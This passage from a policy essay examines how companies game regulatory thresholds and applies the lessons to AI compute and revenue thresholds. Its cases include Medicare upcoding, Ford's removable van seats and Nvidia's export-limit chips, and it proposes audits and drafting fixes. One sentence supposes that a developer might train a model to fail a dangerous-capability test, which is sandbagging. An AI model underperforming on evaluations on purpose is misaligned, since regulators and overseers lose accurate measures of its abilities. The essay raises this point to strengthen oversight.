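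In a 2005 study, the economist Leemore Dafny used a cleaner test, based on a price change unrelated to patients' health. Many diagnosis groups came in pairs, with a higher price for patients with complications. Until 1988, patients aged 70 or over automatically went into the higher-paying group. Medicare then dropped the age rule and recalculated its prices, which widened the price gap within many pairs by different amounts.

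Dafny found that recorded complications rose most in the patient groups where the price gap had widened most, especially at for-profit hospitals. Sicker patients alone would not explain that pattern. She also found no sign that hospitals gave patients in those groups more intensive or better care, as one would expect if they had really been sicker.

Her design shows that hospitals responded to the price, but it doesn't show that the new codes were false. A hospital that had never bothered to record a mild complication might start doing so once it paid more, which would make its records more accurate.

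### Searching harder for illness

Better record-keeping and upcoding are even harder to tell apart in Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare run by private insurers. The program covered 55 percent of eligible people in 2025, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. The government pays the insurer a yearly amount for each member, adjusted by a risk score that depends heavily on the diagnoses in the member's records.

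*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure. His insurer receives about $10,900 a year for him. If the insurer reviews his medical records and adds a diagnosis of morbid obesity, the payment rises 18 percent, to about $12,900.

The man may well be obese, so this is closer to measuring differently than to relabelling. Doctors in traditional Medicare need to record only the diagnoses that support the services they bill for. Private insurers also send members health questionnaires and search their old records, sometimes with AI. KFF found that these searches, known as chart reviews, raised payments for one member in six.

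*Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) estimates how much of the difference in risk scores between private plans and traditional Medicare comes from recording practices by looking at the average score of everyone in a local market. Comparing the two groups directly would not isolate this effect, because healthier or sicker people may prefer private plans. When people move from traditional Medicare to private plans, the health of the whole market stays the same, so its average risk score should too, unless private plans record more diagnoses.

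Suppose everyone in a county would have a score of 1.00 under traditional Medicare, and private plans add 10 percent. With 20 percent of people in private plans, the county's average is

0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 1.10 = 1.02.

If the private share grows from 20 to 30 percent, the average rises from 1.02 to 1.03. Dividing the increase of 0.01 by the shift of 10 percentage points gives the 10 percent difference, without examining any patients. The estimate would be wrong only if the county's people also became sicker for other reasons as private enrolment grew.

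Geruso and Layton found that private plans raised scores by 6 to 16 percent. Newer estimates are in the table. The last two allow for the government's 5.9 percent cut to all private plans' scores.

| Estimate | Private plans' scores above traditional Medicare's |
|---|---|
| Geruso and Layton | 6–16% |
| MedPAC, for 2024 | About 14% |
| MedPAC, for 2026 | About 10% |
| MedPAC, for 2026, after the cut | About 4% |
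| Medicare staff, for 2022 under the current formula, after the cut | 1.5–2.0% |

The two lowest figures are compatible because insurers record more diagnoses each year, so the gap would have grown between 2022 and 2026. MedPAC puts the cost of the remaining 4 percent at $22 billion in 2026. A larger sum, $57 billion, arises because people who cost less than their scores predict tend to choose private plans, an effect unrelated to coding.

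MedPAC attributes the higher scores to more complete records, fraud and other causes, and says that the available data are often not enough to tell these causes apart. The formula overpays an insurer that records more diagnoses, even if every one is true, because statisticians estimate the cost of each diagnosis from traditional Medicare's less complete records. Similarly, a compute threshold would cover too many models if legislators chose it using estimates of pre-training alone and developers then counted every stage.

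### A van with temporary seats

Customs law has clearer cases of companies changing the product itself. The United States charges a 25 percent duty on imported cargo vans and 2.5 percent on passenger vehicles. The Court of International Trade traces the higher rate to a retaliatory duty known as the "chicken tax".

From 2009, Ford imported Transit Connect vans from its factory in Turkey. Customers ordered them as two-seat cargo vans, but Ford shipped them with a second row of seats and paid the duty rate for passenger vehicles. After the vans cleared customs, workers at the port removed the seats and bolted a steel panel over the gap. The seats lowered the duty on a $20,000 van from $5,000 to $500.

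Ford also made the seats cheaper over time. The Federal Circuit's 2019 appeal ruling, *Ford Motor Company v. United States*, describes a version with no headrests, fewer supporting wires and cheaper fabric than the front seats had. The trial court had ruled for Ford in 2017, relying on the principle that officials classify goods in the condition in which they arrive, and these vans arrived with seats.

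The appeals court reversed that decision. It accepted that much of the van's structure resembled a passenger car's, since it shared a chassis with the Ford Focus. But the lower rate applies to vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons", and the court held that this wording requires considering intended use. The evidence showed that Ford planned to scrap the seats in the United States before anyone used them.

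Ford agreed in 2024 to pay $365 million in a settlement that did not determine liability. According to the Justice Department's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty*, the settlement covered hundreds of thousands of vans and also resolved claims that Ford had understated the value of some of them.

A much older dispute ended differently because Congress had worded the law differently. In the nineteenth century, the United States charged a lower duty on dark sugar than on light sugar because colour was a rough guide to purity. Some producers darkened fairly pure sugar before shipping it. In the early 1880s, the Supreme Court held that customs officers had to go by colour, since that was the test in the law. Congress responded in 1883 by adding a test of sugar content.

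The American compute thresholds are worded like the sugar tariff, because they depend only on the number of operations, not on what the developer designed the model to do. A court that found deliberate avoidance would therefore have much weaker grounds for ruling against the developer than the judges had in Ford's case. Changing the criterion, as Congress did for sugar, would be more reliable than litigation.

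### Chips just under the export limits

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has repeatedly adapted its products to American export limits. In October 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that reached limits for both processing performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both. Within weeks, the company was offering the A800, which had the same processing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600.

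Nvidia then made a similar version of its next chip, the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2,000 of them to train its V3 model, which was among the strongest open models when it appeared in December 2024. The slower connections were a disadvantage, but they did not prevent the kind of training the limits were meant to hinder.

In October 2023, the department dropped the data-exchange condition, so that both chips needed a licence. The new test relied on a performance score:

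score = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation.

The A800 scores 312 × 16, or 4,992, which is above the main limit of 4,800. Lower limits applied to chips with a lot of processing power for their size, because otherwise a buyer could combine several small chips to replace a large one.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scores 2,368 (148 × 16), just below one of the lower limits, which began at 2,400. The H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training, but its fast memory made it useful for running trained models. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too. The government relented that July, and in December President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the more powerful H200, so the later changes reflect trade policy as much as chip design.

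Unlike Ford's seats, the changes to these chips were permanent. Nvidia was also open about them, so it would be hard to call them deceptive. The 2022 rule was weak because it applied only to chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could reduce whichever property mattered less to its customers.

### What is known about AI laws

No study yet seems to have shown that an AI developer kept a model below a legal compute threshold to avoid the duties that apply above it. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI attributes this to a technical choice, not to regulation.

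The rest is mostly prediction. If Heim and Koessler are right that cutting compute also weakens a model, the regulator loses little when a developer cuts it to escape a duty. They regard efficiency improvements as gradual progress in the field, not as circumvention.

This argument is strong for a developer far above the threshold but weak for one just above it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms for language models contribute as much as a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer that cut a training run from 5 × 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁶ would give up about 21 months of progress, and few developers could do that and stay competitive. A developer that cut a run from 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 0.99 × 10²⁶ would give up about six weeks.

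Some methods also produce more capable systems than others for the same amount of counted compute, and a legal threshold gives developers another reason to prefer them. The strength of that reason depends partly on which compute the law counts. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, partly because later stages have usually needed little compute and are repeated many times. Under such a rule, developers could reduce their totals by shifting work into later stages. The EU and California count those stages.

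*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* connects this danger to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Avoidance will be hard to observe because training more efficiently saves a developer money whatever the law says, so efficient training is not by itself evidence of avoidance.

### The $500 million line

The $500 million annual revenue threshold in the American statutes creates other opportunities for strategic reclassification. The best-known developers earn far too much to plausibly get below it. The threshold matters more for younger laboratories and for companies that can choose where to record their sales.

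The simplest way to get under a revenue threshold would be to split a company. Suppose a firm with $2 billion in sales moves its AI laboratory into a subsidiary that sells nothing. California counts the revenue of all companies under common control, so the laboratory would still exceed the threshold.

Counting affiliates together works less well when nobody clearly controls the laboratory. Suppose a cloud company owns 30 percent of a laboratory, without controlling it, and sells access to the laboratory's model. Customers pay the cloud company $900 million a year, and it passes $300 million on to the laboratory. Only the $300 million counts as the laboratory's revenue, so the laboratory avoids the heaviest duties. The partners may have had ordinary commercial reasons for this arrangement. A legislature could close the gap by counting what customers pay for a developer's models, no matter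 which company collects the money.

California also bases the classification on revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a laboratory whose revenue grew from $400 million in 2026 to $4 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until 2028. The company does not have to plan this delay, but it could cover the whole commercial life of a model. The legislature could have the duties begin three months after revenue passes the threshold.

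Spanish tax records show that companies respond to revenue thresholds. Spain's tax agency has a special unit that monitors companies with more than €6 million in revenue. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found that more companies than expected reported revenue just below that amount, a pattern economists call bunching.

### Looking for bunching

A bunching test estimates how many cases would fall near a line if the line did not exist, usually from the numbers on either side, and compares this estimate with the actual count. The table applies the test to 25 invented models. The top of each range is 1.25 times the bottom.

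| Training compute (10²⁶ operations) | Models |
|---|---|
| 0.51–0.64 | 5 |
| 0.64–0.80 | 4 |
| 0.80–1.00 (just below the threshold) | 7 |
| 1.00–1.25 (just above the threshold) | 2 |
| 1.25–1.56 | 4 |
| 1.56–1.95 | 3 |

The four ranges away from the threshold contain an average of 4 models each. The range just below the threshold has 7 and the range just above has 2, which is the pattern avoidance would produce. But if the expected count is 4, a range would contain 7 or more models by chance about 11 percent of the time. With a hundred times as many models, the range just below would have 700 where 400 were expected, and chance would not plausibly explain the difference.

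The test is weaker still because the expected figure of 4 comes from only 16 models. Measurement error is also a problem, since the 30 percent margin that the European Commission allows is wider than the ranges in the table. If two of the seven models just below the threshold were really just above it, the counts would be 5 and 4, and the pattern would disappear. Developers might also choose budgets near 10²⁶ because it is a round number. Comparing models planned before and after the law would help check this, but it would divide only 25 models into two groups.

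A regulator should still make such a table every year, as a reason to ask questions and not as proof. With so few models, it can ask each developer near the threshold how much compute it first planned to use, and when and why it changed the plan. The judges in Ford's case had evidence of the reasons for the design, so they did not need statistics on thousands of importers. A dated training plan could provide similar evidence if the law required developers to keep it.

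### Audits

Audits work best against false labels and favourable measurements, because the auditor can compare the company's figure with the original records. In Medicare Advantage, the difficulty has been auditing at scale. *Federal Court Vacates 2023 Rule*, by the actuarial firm Milliman, explains a rule that let the government audit a small sample of the members under an insurer's contract and project the result to the whole contract.

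Suppose auditors check 200 members and find overpayments averaging $50 per member, or $10,000 in total. If the contract covers 100,000 members, the projected overpayment is $5 million. An insurer that had to repay only the $10,000 would have little reason to be careful.

A federal court struck down the rule in September 2025 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the method was sound. Georgetown Law's *Humana Inc. et al. v. Kennedy et al* shows that the two sides were still arguing the appeal in May 2026. A legislature that wants an AI regulator to rely on audits should therefore write the regulator's power and the main features of the method into the statute.

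The regulator could check the compute records of every model reported at between 70 and 100 percent of the threshold, along with a few smaller ones chosen at random, so it wouldn't need to project from samples. It could compare these records with the data-centre operator's records of chip use. Because the operator's records can include repeated calculations and failed experiments, the regulator should ask about any difference between the two figures before imposing a penalty.

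The size of the penalty matters as much as the number of audits. According to Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay 365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo Vans* (2024), about $183 million of Ford's $365 million payment replaced lost duties, and the rest was penalties. If a company saves $183 million by avoiding a duty and pays $365 million when officials catch it, avoidance loses money only if they catch it more than half the time. This calculation leaves out legal costs, interest and reputational damage. If detection is less likely, penalties have to be higher to make avoidance unprofitable.

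### Recalibration

Officials can also correct for strategic behaviour without proving who engaged in it, as they do with the 5.9 percent cut to Medicare Advantage scores. If scores are 10 percent too high, the cut leaves them about 3.5 percent too high (1.10 × 0.941 ≈ 1.035), which rounds to MedPAC's figure of 4 percent.

A uniform cut to scores is easy to administer but unfair to careful insurers. An insurer that codes exactly as traditional Medicare does would have scores 5.9 percent too low, while one that codes 20 percent more intensively would still have scores about 13 percent too high. In 2024, 16 percent of members were in plans that coded below the level the cut assumes, while eight organisations averaged more than 20 percent above traditional Medicare. Insurers with higher scores can offer more extra benefits and attract more members, so careful insurers also lose business.

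Brookings' *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice* argues that the cut is probably still too small, and that a larger one could avoid some of the compliance costs of more specific measures. KFF describes another proposal, which would make larger cuts for insurers with a history of intensive coding. That would be fairer, but officials would have to estimate each insurer's coding separately.

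A more targeted approach relies less on the information that companies can most easily influence. In UT Austin's *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of 2 Billion* (2015), Geruso recommends giving less weight to the diagnoses most open to manipulation. Medicare's current formula, phased in between 2024 and 2026, partly does this. According to Georgetown CHIR's *The Game(ing) isn’t Over*, the formula reclassifies some commonly coded diagnoses that had raised payments without a matching increase in care. MedPAC estimates that the new formula reduced the coding difference by 2.9 percentage points in each year of the phase-in.

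The *CY 2027 Rate Announcement* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, goes further. Starting in 2027, it excludes diagnoses that come only from a chart review with no link to a visit or service, except for people who switch insurers. The agency expects this to lower payments by 1.5 percent. KFF warns that the effect could be smaller, because unlinked reviews supplied only about a third of the diagnoses that chart reviews added in 2022, and insurers may put more effort into linking reviews to visits or services.

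According to an analysis that KFF cites, insurers passed on to their members only 17 to 24 percent of the expected reduction in payments in the first two years of the new formula, although they say that such changes force them to cut benefits.

For AI, the equivalent of the uniform cut would be a lower compute threshold. If audits showed that developers' estimates were 20 percent too low on average, the regulator could lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 8 × 10²⁵. Developers who counted honestly would face a stricter rule because others had undercounted. With so few models, it makes more sense to correct individual figures and tighten the counting rule that produces the largest errors.

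### Anti-avoidance clauses and a second criterion

Many tax laws let officials disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid tax. An AI law could have a similar clause, but a broad version would leave developers unsure whether the law applied to them. A company that stopped training at 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations might have run out of money, found that the model had stopped improving, or wanted to avoid the law, and some companies would probably have all three reasons.

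The clause should therefore concentrate on changes that do not last or exist only on paper. Ford's seats came out before the vans left the port, whereas the A800's slower connections stayed with the chip. By the same reasoning, the regulator could add together:

- compute used before and after a pause, if the developer releases the model just below the threshold and then resumes training it;
- parts of a single training project that a developer has divided among affiliates or given separate names;
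- compute that another company used on the developer's behalf.

A developer that really trains a smaller model and leaves it that way would stay outside the category. If the smaller model is still dangerous, the remedy is to improve the criterion or, in the EU, to use the power to designate individual models below the threshold.

Developers should also be able to find out in advance how a system will be classified. Ford's settlement requires the company to request a ruling from the customs agency on future imports, according to Trade Law Daily. An AI regulator could offer similar rulings before a training run begins. A ruling would protect the developer only if the developer had described the run completely and the run went as planned. The regulator would have to answer within a few weeks.

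A second criterion can reduce avoidance or make it easier, depending on how the drafter joins it to the first. The 2022 chip rule joined its two limits with "and", so Nvidia could avoid the rule by staying under either one. The American statutes do the same for their heaviest duties, which apply only to companies that meet both thresholds, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. A company can escape those duties by staying below either number.

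Joining the criteria with "or" has the opposite effect. If a law covered any model above 10²⁶ operations or above a set score on a test of dangerous abilities, a developer that reduced compute but kept the abilities would still be covered. It might try to lower the score by running the test badly or training the model to fail it, so the regulator would need to run some of the tests itself. New York's abandoned clause on distilled models was a narrower attempt to cover capable models trained with little compute.

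### Smaller steps at the boundary

Drafters can also make avoidance less worthwhile. Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations and expects the duties that apply above 10²⁶ to cost $20 million. Cutting the run by a tenth would lose it $12 million in sales, so it would gain $8 million by staying below the threshold.

If the legislature applied $2 million worth of those duties, such as notification and basic tests, from 10²⁵ operations, and another $8 million worth from 5 × 10²⁵, crossing 10²⁶ would add only $10 million, and cutting computation to stay below that threshold would no longer pay. Each lower threshold would still give developers a smaller incentive to stay below it, so the cheapest duties should come first. More developers would have some duties under this design, and the regulator would have more reports to read.

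Dafny found that hospitals changed their coding most where the price gap between neighbouring categories had widened most, which supports this approach. Ford's two duty rates differed tenfold, far more than a van with cheap rear seats differs from one without them.
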